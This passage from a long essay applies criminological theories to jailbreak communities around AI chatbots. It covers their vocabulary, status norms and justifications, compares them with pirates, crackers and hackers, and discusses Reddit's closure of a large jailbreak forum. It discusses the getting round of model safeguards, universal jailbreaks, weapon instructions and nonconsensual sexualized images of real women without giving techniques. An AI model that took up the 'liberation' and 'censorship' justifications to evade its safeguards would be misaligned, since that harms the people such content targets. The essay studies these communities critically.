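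If she then posts her own prompt, strangers may thank her, improve it and learn her username. Researchers and journalists have seen people do each of these things in jailbreak communities, but no study appears to have followed anyone from their first refused request to becoming well known. The order of events and the change in her opinions are inferences from Becker and Sutherland.

### What the words imply

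Some of the words a newcomer finds on a jailbreak forum already contain a moral judgment. Calling a chatbot "censored" implies that an authority has suppressed something people were entitled to say or hear. "Lobotomized" suggests that someone damaged a healthy mind, and "liberated" suggests that the model was a prisoner. Saying that a company trained its model to decline certain requests describes the same facts without judging whether the company was right. A newcomer who asks for an "uncensored" version has taken a side, perhaps without noticing and without hearing any argument for it.

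People often stop noticing the judgment in a word they use every day. "Uncensored" is now an ordinary label for open-weight models without the usual refusals, and someone may use it without meaning to criticize refusals. "Jailbreak" comes from removing restrictions on iPhones, and probably few people who say it think of prisons. The comparison with iPhones is still flattering to people who jailbreak chatbots, since iPhone jailbreakers were altering phones they had bought, whereas a chatbot runs on someone else's computer. There seem to be no counts of how often forum members use such words, or evidence on whether they adopt them before or after the opinions that go with them.

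We have better evidence on how the first enthusiasts talked, because Inie and colleagues recorded their metaphors. The participants had no agreed name for what they did. Some called it prompt engineering or hacking, and at least 18 rarer terms came up, including "scrying" and "spellcasting". A newcomer in January 2023 therefore had no settled vocabulary to copy.

Participants' most common metaphor treated the model as a fortress. They spoke of backdoors, getting around the walls and exploring the model's limits. This casts the speaker as an explorer or besieger who succeeds by being clever. The metaphor includes the fortress's owner but leaves out bystanders, such as a woman whose photograph someone wants to alter. It is a better fit for a tester who reports a weakness than for a hobbyist who shows everyone how to exploit it.

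Inie and colleagues also identified a metaphor of the model as a captive or servant, but their examples are mostly about controlling the model, not rescuing it. P08 talked of forcing the model to correct what it had done, and another participant spoke of subjugating AI agents, then asked not to have their name attached to the remark. A user on r/ChatGPT similarly wrote that a new version of the group's jailbreak seemed to scare the chatbot "into submission". In the study, only P25 talked of getting the model to "break out". The idea of the jailbreaker as a rescuer, prominent in Pliny's 2025 interviews, barely appears in this early material. It may have spread later, or it may always have belonged mainly to Pliny and a few others.

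Other participants talked about magic, calling prompts spells and models demons. P19 said this came from group chats on Twitter, which is the clearest sign in these interviews that enthusiasts learned a way of talking from one another. Magic could serve as a denial of responsibility, since nobody can foresee what a badly understood spell will do. But P19 liked the metaphor because it kept people honest about how little they understood and stopped them from believing their own hype. P19 also described summoning something and then willing it to act, which is hardly a way to disclaim responsibility. The same metaphor can express quite different attitudes, so inferring a justification from a choice of words is risky.

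A less colourful metaphor may do more to support the idea of liberation. P13 said that morality had been "baked into" the model, and P02 mentioned an "ethics layer" that the company had put on top or baked in. These are fair descriptions of training, but someone who thinks of the ethics as something a company added can easily conclude that the real model lies underneath and that a jailbreak uncovers it.

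### Votes, credit and speed

Jailbreak communities also teach newcomers what to admire. Albert filled Jailbreak Chat partly with prompts he had found on Reddit and elsewhere, and his newsletter had several thousand followers within about two months. Visitors to the site could submit prompts, try other people's and vote them up or down according to how well they worked. Such votes don't measure harm, so a prompt that reliably produces weapon instructions can rank above one that occasionally produces a better poem, without anyone having to argue that harm is unimportant.

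Inie and colleagues also found their participants extremely respectful of other people's work. P10 refused credit for most of the jailbreaks in their blog post, and pointed out that the post showed where each came from. Scholars have similar rules about credit. Giving credit lets members behave honourably in a way that has nothing to do with the company's rules, and probably makes it easier to think of the whole activity as honourable. It also rewards prompt writers, whose names are shared along with their prompts.

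Members can also gain attention by being fast. Inie and colleagues report that people exposed flaws in each major company's new model within hours of its release. Such a race leaves little time to ask who might misuse the flaws, although people who work more slowly might not ask either.

These rewards resemble the status that members of Cohen's delinquent subculture gave one another because respectable society would not. But the early jailbreakers needed that status much less. Their employers included Microsoft, Google and several universities, so a reputation on Twitter added to the respectable careers they already had.

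### Pirates and crackers

Sutherland thought that people learn crime mainly from those close to them, so strangers on a forum may not be able to teach much. Holt and Copes (2010) tested this in *Transferring subcultural knowledge on-line* by studying persistent digital pirates. They interviewed 34 pirates in five countries, 29 of them men, with a median age of 20. They also read 300 posts from a file-sharing site with about 6,000 active members. The data come from 2007.

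Pirates taught one another how to recognize and avoid the risks of downloading, and how to justify it. They shared the beliefs that information should circulate freely, that record companies had brought piracy on themselves through bad practices, and that downloading did not harm artists. Jailbreakers have close counterparts to all three beliefs. Yet the pirates did not see themselves as part of a subculture. Holt and Copes conclude that people can absorb a subculture's knowledge online without fully investing in the group.

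If that holds for jailbreaking, the many forum members who read but never post could still learn the justifications. But interviews with established pirates can't show how much the site changed their minds. Some may have resented record companies for years and joined because other members agreed with them. Jailbreakers could also have brought their opinions from arguments about free speech, older hacker culture or piracy.

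Software crackers, who remove the copy protection from commercial programs, are closer to the people who write jailbreaks. In *What Motivates Software Crackers?*, Goode and Cruise (2006) collected 24 usable questionnaires from crackers recruited through online forums, then interviewed eight crackers by online chat. The challenge was by far the strongest motive. On a 1-to-7 scale, respondents gave an average of 6.17 to the statement that they would crack software for the challenge even if they could not release it, and 6.33 to the statement that they would do it without a group.

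The crackers were just as firm that they would crack software anonymously (6.63), and Goode and Cruise treat status as a by-product of cracking. That may be too generous, since people seldom like to admit that they want applause. One interviewee said that few crackers want to be known personally, "but they don't mind being known by a [nickname]". Another said that "second place doesn't exist in the scene", because a night's work was pointless if somebody else released the crack first, a concern that someone interested only in the puzzle would not have.

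The crackers agreed much less about justifications. In eleven answers they acknowledged that piracy hurts software companies, in six they denied it, and in three they claimed that companies benefit. Eight respondents said they would not crack software from small companies, much like the delinquents who spared certain victims. On average, the crackers agreed fairly strongly that people should pay for the software they use. One admitted trying, "not entirely successfully", to find a morally defensible set of rules.

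If members learned a ready-made set of excuses from their community, crackers who frequented the same few forums should have given more similar answers than they did. The sample is tiny and self-selected, and members may have learned different excuses on different forums. Still, the crackers look more like people who share a hobby and have each come to terms with it in their own way. Skilled jailbreak authors may be similar, in which case the shared slogans would matter more to their followers than to them.

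### Copying without joining

The comparison with crackers fails for most people who use jailbreaks. Removing copy protection takes specialized skill, and people who spend years acquiring it have plenty of time to absorb other crackers' opinions. Anyone who can write a sentence can try to persuade a chatbot to break its rules, and P13 challenged friends and family to do it as a game. Most jailbreak users are more like people who download cracked programs, though even those people have to find the file and install it.

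People can also use a jailbreak without sharing the community's outlook on censorship. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that he had used one to get ChatGPT to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. He was curious whether a forecast might expose bias.

On the other hand, jailbreaks stop working over time. Inie and colleagues describe prompts as fragile because companies keep updating their models, and Metz found that one popular prompt worked only occasionally on the newly released GPT-4. A cracked program can work for years without its user returning to the site it came from, but a person who relies on other people's jailbreaks has to keep going back for new ones, and may read more complaints about censorship on each visit. Those who return most often would then be most exposed to the justifications, even if they had joined only for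 the prompts.

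## Are jailbreakers making excuses, or do they believe they are right?

People can repeat a forum's complaints about censorship without needing them to ease their conscience. A jailbreaker who thinks the rule is wrong, or has never thought about it, has no qualms about breaking it, so neutralization theory doesn't apply.

Sykes and Matza expected people who fully believe in what they are doing to meet punishment with indignation or a sense of martyrdom, as conscientious objectors did. They thought most delinquents lacked that conviction, but some jailbreakers may have it. Pliny's complaint about "thought police" sounds much more like indignation than guilt.

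### Excuse, conviction or play

Suppose a novelist, a campaigner and a student all use the same jailbreak to get a gory scene out of a chatbot, and each tells a friend that safeguards are censorship. The novelist feels uneasy about breaking terms she agreed to, and calling safeguards censorship makes her feel better. The campaigner thinks no company should decide what adults may read, and would gladly tell the company so. The student wanted to see whether it could be done, and says "censorship" because everybody on the forum does.

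The novelist is making an excuse, the campaigner is acting on a conviction, and the student is playing. All three used the same words, so a researcher who had only those words could not tell their motives apart.

Someone who is playing feels no need to justify it, but play can still hurt people. Inie and colleagues recall the program that brought down the early internet in 1988, which Robert Tappan Morris wrote "simply to see if it could be done".

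The same person can also have several of these attitudes at once. *Meanings that Hackers Assign to their Being a Hacker* (Turgeman-Goldschmidt, 2008) quotes Yif'at, a 19-year-old Israeli soldier who compared hacking to stealing hot buns and chocolate milk with her friends as a child. She said the fun lay "in rebellion for its own sake", then added that governments should not keep information from the public, "So it's also a matter of principle." It is hard to tell from this whether the fun or the principle came first. The order was clearer for seven former hackers interviewed for research published in December 2025, who often began hacking as a kind of game and later blamed victims and played down the harm. That agrees with the panel studies, in which excuses did more to keep people offending than to start them.

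### What would tell them apart?

Four signs might help to separate the three attitudes. The table gives what one would expect of each in a pure form.

| Sign | Excuse | Conviction | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to getting caught | Guilt or embarrassment | Indignation at the rule | Annoyance that the game is over |
| Limits on targets | Spares people whose injury would be hard to excuse | Spares people the cause gives no reason to harm | Picks whatever is difficult or funny |
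| Openness | Hides it from people whose opinion matters | Defends it in public | Shows off the result |
| Response when the grievance is met | Finds another excuse | Stops | Carries on until bored |

None of these signs is reliable alone. Guilt is hard to observe because people who feel it have a reason to hide it, and when an automated email tells them their account is closed, they have nobody to confess to. Indignation is easier to find, but it matters what the person is indignant about. Sykes and Matza noticed that delinquents who acted like martyrs often resented that others got away with the same thing, or blamed bad luck for their arrest. Similarly, a jailbreaker who loses an account and protests that thousands of others still have theirs is objecting to the enforcement and may not object to the rule itself.

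Sykes and Matza took delinquents' refusal to target certain people as a hint that the delinquents doubted the virtue of what they did. But people with convictions have limits too. A pacifist who blocks the gate of an arms factory would not block the gate of a hospital, and this doesn't suggest doubt about pacifism. It matters more whether the limit follows from the reason the person gives. Someone who objects only to censorship of ideas should not object to a filter that stops people from turning a classmate's photograph into a nude image. Some limits are purely tactical. When members of Anonymous, a loose network of activist hackers, discussed targets in a chatroom around the time of Québec's 2012 protests, they seem to have ruled out the traditional news media because they wanted coverage.

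Openness is ambiguous for a different reason. Pliny is open with the members of a large Discord server but uses a pseudonym, and many hobbyists presumably tell their forum things they would not tell their employer. They may keep quiet at work because they are ashamed or only because they want to keep their jobs.

Willingness to stop is probably the best of the four signs, because jailbreakers have to give something up to stop but not to talk. Some evidence suggests that grievances matter. Medical Xpress' *Individuals may legitimize hacking when angry with system or authority* (2020) describes research at the University of Kent in which people were more likely to see the hacking of an organization as legitimate if they felt it had ignored their demands. Their anger at the organization accounted for this. However, the research concerns people judging somebody else's hacking, so it doesn't show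 that hackers would stop if the organization listened.

In August 2026, Anthropic's biology filter began to let far more harmless requests through. This unintentionally created a test of whether jailbreakers believe their own justifications, though nobody appears to have checked the results. People who had jailbroken the model only to get harmless answers about biology should mostly have stopped, while people who had used the filter as an excuse should have moved on to another complaint.

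### Three people, four signs

In April 2026 the Guardian reported on Valen Tagliabue, a jailbreaker who discloses findings privately and described feeling distressed. That distress could be the guilt that neutralization theory predicts, but a person can also be upset by what a model writes without thinking it was wrong to make the model write it.

The private disclosure is stronger evidence of Tagliabue's attitude. Someone who thought safeguards were censorship would have little reason to help a company repair them. Tagliabue's conduct fits a belief that safeguards should work, which is nearly the opposite of the campaigner's view. P09, a hobbyist interviewed by Inie and colleagues, similarly hoped to steer AI "in a direction that is thoughtful and responsible". If companies welcome such reports, the jailbreakers who make them may have no broken rule to justify.

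Pliny is harder to classify. Pliny argues in public and seems more indignant than ashamed, which suggests conviction. But play may also be a motive, since Pliny loves to win and would probably continue even if the companies met every complaint. In July 2026, Pliny withheld a jailbreak said to work on all models. If safeguards had little to do with real-world safety, as Pliny had told Latent Space, publishing it should have done the public little harm and freed a great deal of information.

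Withholding it therefore suggests that Pliny accepts at least part of the purpose of safeguards, which is to keep some capabilities from reaching everybody at once. Pliny could have withheld it merely out of prudence, since the United States had restricted access to an Anthropic model over a jailbreak only the month before. But if Pliny thinks some methods are too dangerous to post, the universal jailbreaks that Pliny did post, each for a particular model, need a justification by Pliny's own standard. Neutralization theory can apply to those jailbreaks even if it does not apply to the song lyrics and system prompts.

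People who trade sexualized images of real women show hardly any sign of believing they are right. A company could satisfy their grievance only by making the pictures. The 4chan users who asked one another about arrests and moved extreme material to private channels were afraid of the law, which is different from feeling guilty or indignant. Someone who believed he was right would presumably be willing to tell the woman in the picture what he had done and why.

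Jailbreak communities also largely lack limits on whom they victimize. Sykes and Matza wrote that delinquents were more willing to victimize people who were socially distant from them, so friends tended to be safe. The 4chan user who claimed to have made images of every girl they knew had chosen the people those delinquents would have been most likely to spare. Such a person may be making an excuse, for instance that the picture is fake, or may be amusing themselves. They may also simply not care about the women. Someone who doesn't care has no guilt to neutralize but isn't acting on principle, so a lack of guilt is poor evidence that a person believes they are right.

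### Offenders who have to excuse being good

Volkan Topalli, who later worked on one of the panel studies, described offenders who seemed to reverse the pattern neutralization theory predicts. For a study published in 2005, Topalli interviewed active drug dealers, street robbers and carjackers in parts of St. Louis with high unemployment, widespread drug use and few city services. They wanted to see themselves as living by the "code of the streets", under which respectable conduct could be a failing. When they drifted, it was into good behaviour, such as holding a legitimate job or being a good father, which they then had to reconcile with their self-image.

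Other criminologists have questioned how far this goes. *Neutralization Without Drift* draws on interviews with carjackers and finds that they neutralized their bad conduct even though they never moved far from a life of crime. So even people deeply committed to offending may keep some conventional scruples, and researchers shouldn't assume that an offender who shows no guilt feels no need for excuses.

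Something like Topalli's reversal could occur in a jailbreak community that prizes openness, although a hobby whose early enthusiasts worked at Microsoft and Google is very different from street robbery in St. Louis. Most outsiders would call it responsible to keep a jailbreak secret or hand it to a company, but a member who does so may have to explain it to the other members. John V's account of when Pliny's group accepts secrecy reads like an explanation of this kind. One remark proves little, since people explain any departure from their usual habits. But researchers looking for a counterculture of the sort Cohen described could examine what members apologize to one another for. If they apologize for withholding a method but never for posting one, the group's norms have diverged from those of the society around it.

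### Hackers without shame

Hackers are a closer comparison. Turgeman-Goldschmidt, a sociologist, interviewed 54 self-described hackers (51 of them men) in Israel in 1998 and 1999, for an average of three hours each. Their offenses included copying software illegally, breaking into computers and cheating telephone networks, but only six had a criminal record. Turgeman-Goldschmidt concludes that they felt no shame and saw themselves as "positive deviants", people who broke boundaries because they were exceptionally able. Those who had moved on to respectable jobs did not describe themselves as reformed, and none expressed guilt about the past.

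They did give reasons, but they avoided one kind. Turgeman-Goldschmidt (2012), in *Between Hackers and White-Collar Offenders*, reports that hackers, unlike white-collar offenders, did not deny responsibility or tell a "sad tale" about how circumstances had driven them to it. Hutchings, in *Hacking and Fraud*, notes that Walkley had argued the opposite, that denial of responsibility was the technique with the most support in computer crime. Walkley did not test this on anybody, so Turgeman-Goldschmidt's interviews deserve more weight. The finding also makes sense, because hackers who want admiration for their skill cannot easily claim that the break-in was an accident. The same applies to anyone who wants credit for a jailbreak, which may be why the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed rarely denied responsibility.

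The reasons they did give were mixed. Gal (2003), in *Criminals with a Microsoft touch*, reports that 83% of the 54 cited curiosity and a wish to learn, while 72% thought software prices were unjustifiably high. Eran, who owned a computer firm, described a teacher who had got him expelled from school. A compact-disc player bought with a stolen credit card later arrived at her house. Eran thought she deserved the trouble, which is clearly a denial of the victim. His justification leaves out the card's owner, who had done nothing to him.

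Ami, a 19-year-old computer science student, sounds more like someone with a conviction. He felt "a moral commitment to screw Microsoft" by copying its programs, but thought it wrong to copy from small companies that lived off their software. That limit follows from his reason for copying, as we would expect if he sincerely believed it. He even admitted that copying Microsoft's software had the drawback of helping to spread it. But acting on his belief also got him free software, and an interview can't show whether he would have started paying if Microsoft had halved its prices.

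The case of Neli, a 16-year-old hacker, shows how a cause can serve an existing motive. Neli described learning to hack as proof that he could do whatever others could, and he enjoyed the power to change and destroy things. He then attacked the websites of Hamas and neo-Nazis, called himself the state's guardian, and became a celebrity at school. Turgeman-Goldschmidt thinks this choice of targets let him present himself as morally better. He may have been sincere about Israel's enemies, but they were also the targets his neighbours were least likely to criticize, so someone who wanted the thrill without the blame would have chosen much the same ones.

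Few people tried to shame these hackers, so it is not surprising that they felt little shame. Their families were proud of them, and some used the free software and telephone calls. A judge dismissed one break-in at a newspaper as a prank. When an Israeli hacker known as the Analyzer got into the Pentagon's computers, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called him superb. Because the hackers faced so little disapproval, they had at most their own guilt to neutralize. Jailbreakers had a similar experience in 2023, when OpenAI's president praised their efforts.

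The interviews also contain plenty of evidence that people hacked for fun. *Hackers' accounts* (2005), based on the same 54 people, describes hacking as a new form of entertainment. According to Gal, two of them broke into Turgeman-Goldschmidt's own computer after failing to get the names of the other interviewees. She had listened to them sympathetically and had nothing to do with the price of software, so it is hard to see a grievance behind the break-in.

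The interviews are limited evidence about jailbreakers. They are more than 25 years old, many participants were recruited through other participants, and Turgeman-Goldschmidt set out to record how hackers interpret their lives, not to check whether they were right. People who enjoy being thought brilliant may also hide their regrets from an interviewer.

### A rule that children thought unfair

In a more recent case, from Australia, the rule-breakers thought the rule was unfair but did not treat breaking it as a matter of principle. A law that took effect on 10 December 2025 requires social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. In the following weeks, Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues held five focus groups with 15 children aged 12 to 16 for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026).

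Most of the children thought the ban was unfair and didn't work. They or their friends had entered false birthdays, opened second accounts or used an older relative's face for the age check. One girl said somebody had passed it wearing a Santa beard. They often laughed as they told these stories. A 14-year-old boy called the ban "so much bullshit" and accused the government of showing off, and others said the ban left out Discord. Under any ordinary coding scheme, these remarks count as condemnation of the condemners.

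Yet Nansen and colleagues conclude that the children mostly wanted to keep their accounts, not to protest. Several had lied about their age long before the ban, to get past the platforms' earlier minimum of 13. Someone who has clicked through an age question since primary school may see it as a formality, and their criticism of the government may be sincere but have little to do with why they clicked.

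Some of the children did respect the rule or someone behind it. One held back from the face scan because she didn't know whether her parents would allow it. A 13-year-old thought she wouldn't look old enough and probably shouldn't push it, since the rules were there "for a reason". She also hoped the ban would give younger children "a minute to still be kids". Others thought the ban would work better for children who had never had an account. So a child could think the ban was sensible for a younger sister but unfair to someone who already had friends on Snapchat. That is a claim about how the rule should be written, and not necessarily an excuse.

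This group was small, urban and middle-class, and children may exaggerate their daring in front of friends. Nansen and colleagues also describe the children sympathetically, as bearers of rights who find their way around an imposed system, which makes the researchers less likely to call an excuse an excuse. Even so, the study suggests that many people who get past a chatbot's refusal may think the refusal silly, say so if asked, and give the matter no further thought. Such people did not need this opinion to start, and they feel no duty to act on it.

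### Does the theory side with the company?

Critics can object that neutralization theory is biased toward whoever makes the rules. Calling a reason a neutralization treats it as a way of coping with a rule, which seems to assume that the rule deserves obedience. A jailbreaker who disagrees with the rule then can't make her case, because researchers will count each argument she offers as another neutralization. For example, they will classify criticism of the company as "condemning the condemners" and a defense of free speech as an "appeal to higher loyalties."

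An older case shows how strong this point is. In the United States in the 1850s, federal law forbade people to shelter anyone who had escaped from slavery. An abolitionist who hid a fugitive might have said that the lawmakers were corrupt, that the slaveholder had no right to the person who had escaped, and that God's law came first. A researcher could match these statements to three techniques on the 1957 list. But the abolitionist was right on every point, and a method that puts these statements in the same category as a car thief's leaves out that fact, which is the most important one about them.

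This problem arises in research on activists. DeTardo-Bora, Clark and Gardner (2019), in *I Did What I Believe Is Right*, analysed public comments by people who had taken part in Anonymous operations against American targets between 2008 and 2013. They divided the comments into 384 passages and found neutralizations in 238 of them, or 62%. In more than half of those 238, participants condemned the condemners, appealed to a higher moral principle or denied the victim. Several participants described their actions as protest or civil disobedience.

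The count is a fair description of how these activists talked. But political movements almost by definition criticize their opponents or appeal to a principle, so a high count was almost certain whatever the participants felt. Coleman and Ralph argue in *Anon hackers are ‘criminals’ in so far as …* that most hackers have a stated or implied critique of the laws they are willing to break, and that anyone analysing them must consider how well a given law serves freedom and security. Their argument is, if anything, stronger for a chatbot's rules, because a legislature answers to voters, whereas a company writes its terms of use alone and can change them next week.

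Defenders of the theory reasonably reply that it describes what a reason does for the person who holds it, whether or not the reason is true. On this view, a researcher can call the novelist's remark about censorship a neutralization and also agree with it.

The reply works, but it makes the theory harder to use. To tell whether a reason neutralizes guilt, a researcher has to know whether the person accepted the rule and felt some discomfort about breaking it, and a forum comment seldom reveals either. The abolitionist who thought the fugitive law had no authority was not neutralizing, but an Anonymous member who thought it was generally wrong to knock a website offline and made an exception for a hated target probably was. Both could have given the same justification, and DeTardo-Bora and colleagues could have coded it the same way. So the objection succeeds against researchers who count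 justifications and infer hidden guilt, but the theory still applies to the people it was meant to describe.

Sincere belief does not settle whether someone is right, though. Faunalytics' *Techniques Of Neutralization In Animal Rights Activists* summarizes a study of anonymous statements by the Animal Liberation Front, whose members break the law for the sake of animals. The statements contained several of the familiar neutralization techniques and an "appeal to a higher moral principle". Colvin and Pisoiu, in *When Being Bad is Good*, apply the 1957 list of techniques to stories of right-wing violence. Some people in both movements were surely convinced that they were right.

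These movements also suggest why excuse and conviction are so hard to separate. An activist may have no doubt that animals should be free but still feel uneasy about burning down a laboratory where a cleaner might be working, so she may need an excuse for the arson even though she needs none for the cause. Similarly, a jailbreaker may sincerely believe that a chatbot should write erotica for adults, and use that belief to quiet a doubt about posting a method that also unlocks weapon instructions. Whether such a person is making excuses depends on which rule we are asking about.

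### Is it civil disobedience?

If some jailbreakers are really dissenting, civil disobedience might describe them better than neutralization does. The best-known definition comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who described civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that usually aims to change a law or policy. People who commit it show their respect for law in general by acting openly and accepting the legal consequences.

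Most jailbreaking doesn't fit the description of civil disobedience well. A user who gets a forbidden story in private has made no public appeal, and wants the story more than a change of policy. Those who publish usually do so under a pseudonym, which limits the consequences they have to accept. The rule is often only a contract term, and a customer who objects can cancel the contract and say why, which citizens can't do with a law.

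Publishing a company's secret system prompt comes closer to civil disobedience. It is nonviolent, addresses the public, and directly defies the practice it protests, as a sit-in at a segregated lunch counter did. Someone who did this under their own name and accepted the loss of their account would meet nearly all of Rawls's conditions, except that they would be breaking a company's terms rather than a law.

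But it isn't always fair to demand publicity. The abolitionist who hid a fugitive kept it secret because telling the authorities would have defeated the purpose. Rawls had a separate name for this, conscientious evasion, and gave secret violations of a fugitive slave law as the example. A patient does something similar when she quietly gets around a chatbot's filter because she thinks it shouldn't block an explanation of her own lab results, though the stakes are trivial by comparison. She breaks only the rule she rejects, and only as far as she needs to. She isn't trying to persuade anyone, and she may have no guilt to relieve.

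Posting a universal jailbreak would be much harder to defend as conscientious evasion, because the jailbreak also bypasses rules that few jailbreakers say they reject.

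## Does treating jailbreakers as adversaries strengthen their identity?

Companies and platforms have good reasons to stop people from posting universal jailbreaks, but punishment can change people in unintended ways. A hobbyist who loses an account over a dirty joke may give up jailbreaking, or she may decide that the company is her enemy, seek out people who agree, and start to think of herself as a jailbreaker. Criminologists have theories that predict each outcome and plenty of evidence about other rule-breakers, but nobody appears to have measured how punishment affects jailbreakers.

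### Why punishment might backfire

In *Social Pathology* (1951), the sociologist Edwin Lemert distinguished primary from secondary deviance. Primary deviance is rule-breaking that people do not regard as part of who they are, such as a student's occasional shoplifting. If others find out and punish and avoid her, she may come to organize her life and self-image around being a thief, partly to cope with their reaction. Lemert called this secondary deviance. Howard Becker developed the idea in *Outsiders* (1963). He pointed out that a label such as "addict" can outweigh everything else people know about someone. Employers may refuse to hire him, and he may then earn a living illegally and seek out others with the same label.

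Labelling depends largely on people who know the offender. A university that publicly expelled a student for jailbreaking could start the process. A company that closes a pseudonymous account probably couldn't, because the user's friends and teachers never hear about it and she can often open another account the same day. Labelling could still have a weaker effect online if a user who loses access to an ordinary forum spends more time with committed jailbreakers. She may also welcome the label, since someone who thinks of herself as exceptionally able, as the hackers Turgeman-Goldschmidt studied did, might take a ban as a compliment.

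Labelling theory does not explain why the same punishment reforms one person and hardens another. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman tried to explain this in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993). Sherman argued that punishment leads to defiance, meaning more or worse offending out of pride, when four conditions hold together:

- The offender thinks the punishment is unfair, for instance because it is arbitrary or the punisher is disrespectful.
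- The offender has weak ties to the punisher or to the community the punisher represents.
- The offender sees the punishment as a rejection of them as a person, and not only of the act.
- The offender refuses to acknowledge the shame that the punishment causes.

Punishment should deter people who have strong ties, think it fair and admit their shame. It may make no difference to people for whom these factors roughly cancel out. An engineer who works at Google and jailbreaks chatbots for fun has colleagues whose respect is worth keeping. A teenager who knows OpenAI only from having his requests repeatedly refused on its website has almost no tie to the company, so he is more likely to respond with defiance.

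Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that one feels is being taken away. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the term in 1966. The urge grows with the importance of the freedom and the seriousness of the threat. It requires neither a label nor a punishment, so a single refusal could provoke it. Pliny's dislike of being told no is close to a textbook example. But unlike an identity, which lasts, the urge may pass once the user gets round the refusal or loses interest.

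The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite thought that disapproval could help or harm depending on how people expressed it and what they did next. In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), he contrasted stigmatizing shaming, which makes the offender an outcast, with reintegrative shaming, which condemns the act but treats the offender as a member of the community and ends in forgiveness. Suspending a user for a month, explaining which post broke which rule and then letting the user back is close to reintegrative shaming, while a platform that closes the account for good and calls jailbreakers criminals stigmatizes them. Both responses punish the post, since reintegrative shaming also condemns the act.

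Deterrence theory makes the opposite prediction to labelling and defiance theories. In the version that goes back to Cesare Beccaria's *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), people weigh what they gain from an offence against the punishment they expect. Punishment that is certain, prompt and severe enough should therefore reduce offending by both the person punished and others who hear about the case. This doesn't require offenders to feel ashamed or change their minds, so a jailbreaker who still thinks safeguards are censorship will stop if the risk of losing a paid account outweighs the fun.

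Both predictions can come true in the same community, with casual members giving up and others becoming more determined. A community can also look more extreme even though no individual has changed. Suppose a forum has 900 casual members and 100 committed ones, and a ban drives away 800 of the casual members but none of the committed. The committed share rises from 10% to 50%, although nobody has become more committed. Showing that punishment strengthened an identity therefore requires following the same people over time.

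### How Reddit closed its largest jailbreak forum

When Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025, the forum had more than 229,000 members. A user on X said Reddit had given no warning, according to PiunikaWeb, and people who tried to visit found a notice saying the forum had violated Rule 8.

Reddit's Rule 8 does not obviously apply to a forum about getting round another company's safeguards. PiunikaWeb describes the rule as usually covering interference with the normal use of Reddit, and WIRED's report, *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*, calls it the "don't break the site" rule. When Reddit later revised the rule, its summary of the changes dealt with automated accounts, unauthorized data scraping, and apps that keep posts after users delete them. Some users guessed that jailbreaks might disrupt Reddit's deals to share data with companies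 such as OpenAI. That is possible, but Reddit does not seem to have explained publicly how the forum broke the rule.

The fake bikini picture on the forum suggests a simpler reason. A Reddit spokesperson told WIRED that the site's rules prohibit "nonconsensual intimate media". The ban notice cited a different rule, Rule 8, but Mwende reports the statement and the ban together, so a reader could easily conclude that Reddit closed the forum over such images. WIRED's questions may still have prompted the ban. If they did, Reddit would have done better to say so, because members would then have known which act was wrong. Instead, hobbyists who had never altered a photograph had to guess what they had done.

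X's new rule against jailbreaking was narrower than it sounded. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) does not mention jailbreaking, only that the terms taking effect on 15 January 2026 added prohibitions against "interfering with the services". CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* quotes a clause in those terms that treats attempts to bypass the platform's controls as misuse, including through "jailbreaking" and "prompt engineering", and reports that the 2024 terms had no such wording. Prompt engineering usually just means wording a request carefully, but the clause seems to cover it only when it is used to get past the controls. The clause protects X's own services, such as Grok, so it may not apply to someone who uses X to post a jailbreak for ChatGPT. According to ConductAtlas, X issued new terms again in October 2026, so the wording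 may have changed.

PiunikaWeb described "what looks like a coordinated effort from major platforms" to shut jailbreaking down. Two decisions in the same month are weak evidence of coordination, and X had its own chatbot to protect. But members could easily have seen the decisions as coordinated too, and defiance depends on how a punishment looks to those punished.

### What the reactions show

Within hours of the ban, PiunikaWeb reported that Discord servers were filling with displaced members and that some were moving their prompts to decentralized platforms, but it gave no numbers. Pliny's server, BASI, is only about a sixth of the forum's size, so Discord would need several more like it to hold everybody. Members who had only read the forum may not have gone anywhere, and others were already on Discord.

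An angry post on RoboRhythms called the ban a "power move", complained that Reddit had given no detailed justification, and predicted that users would "start treating the platform as an adversary". It also argued that open forums let people challenge bad ideas and private ones don't. This reaction is close to what Sherman's theory predicts, since the writer thinks the punishment is arbitrary and aimed at people who were only curious. But the post is one blog's opinion, and it predicts defiance without reporting any.

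More comments of this kind would not settle the question either, because people who are furious about a ban are more likely to write about it than people who don't much care and leave. A former member who joins a Discord server may want solidarity against Reddit or only a prompt that works.

Research on earlier Reddit bans shows how misleading such comments can be. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) examines activity on Voat, a now-closed Reddit rival with looser rules, after Reddit banned several forums. One of them was r/fatpeoplehate, whose members mocked overweight people. The corresponding Voat community had 180 posts and comments in the 90 days before the June 2015 ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after. The share that discussed bans, censorship or moving between the sites fell from about 11% to 1.5%.

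That works out at roughly 20 such comments before the ban and 700 after it, a 35-fold increase, even though their share fell steeply. The newcomers mostly discussed other subjects, which suggests that resentment of Reddit did not become the centre of the community. After Reddit banned r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, the share of such comments on Voat did rise, but only from 0.4% to 1.3%, and the increase depended on how Ahmed treated ambiguous comments.

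Ahmed also found that searching for key phrases was a poor way to find comments about migration between the sites. Only about a fifth of the comments the search flagged were about migration, and it missed 87% of all such comments. Ahmed did not match accounts across the two sites, so the analysis could not show who had moved.

### What other bans did to the people who stayed and left

*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) followed people who had posted in r/fatpeoplehate and a racist forum, both of which Reddit banned in the same summer. The study compared them with similar users of other forums and measured hate speech by counting words typical of the banned forums. More of the former members than expected stopped using Reddit, and those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. The forums they moved to did not become more hateful.

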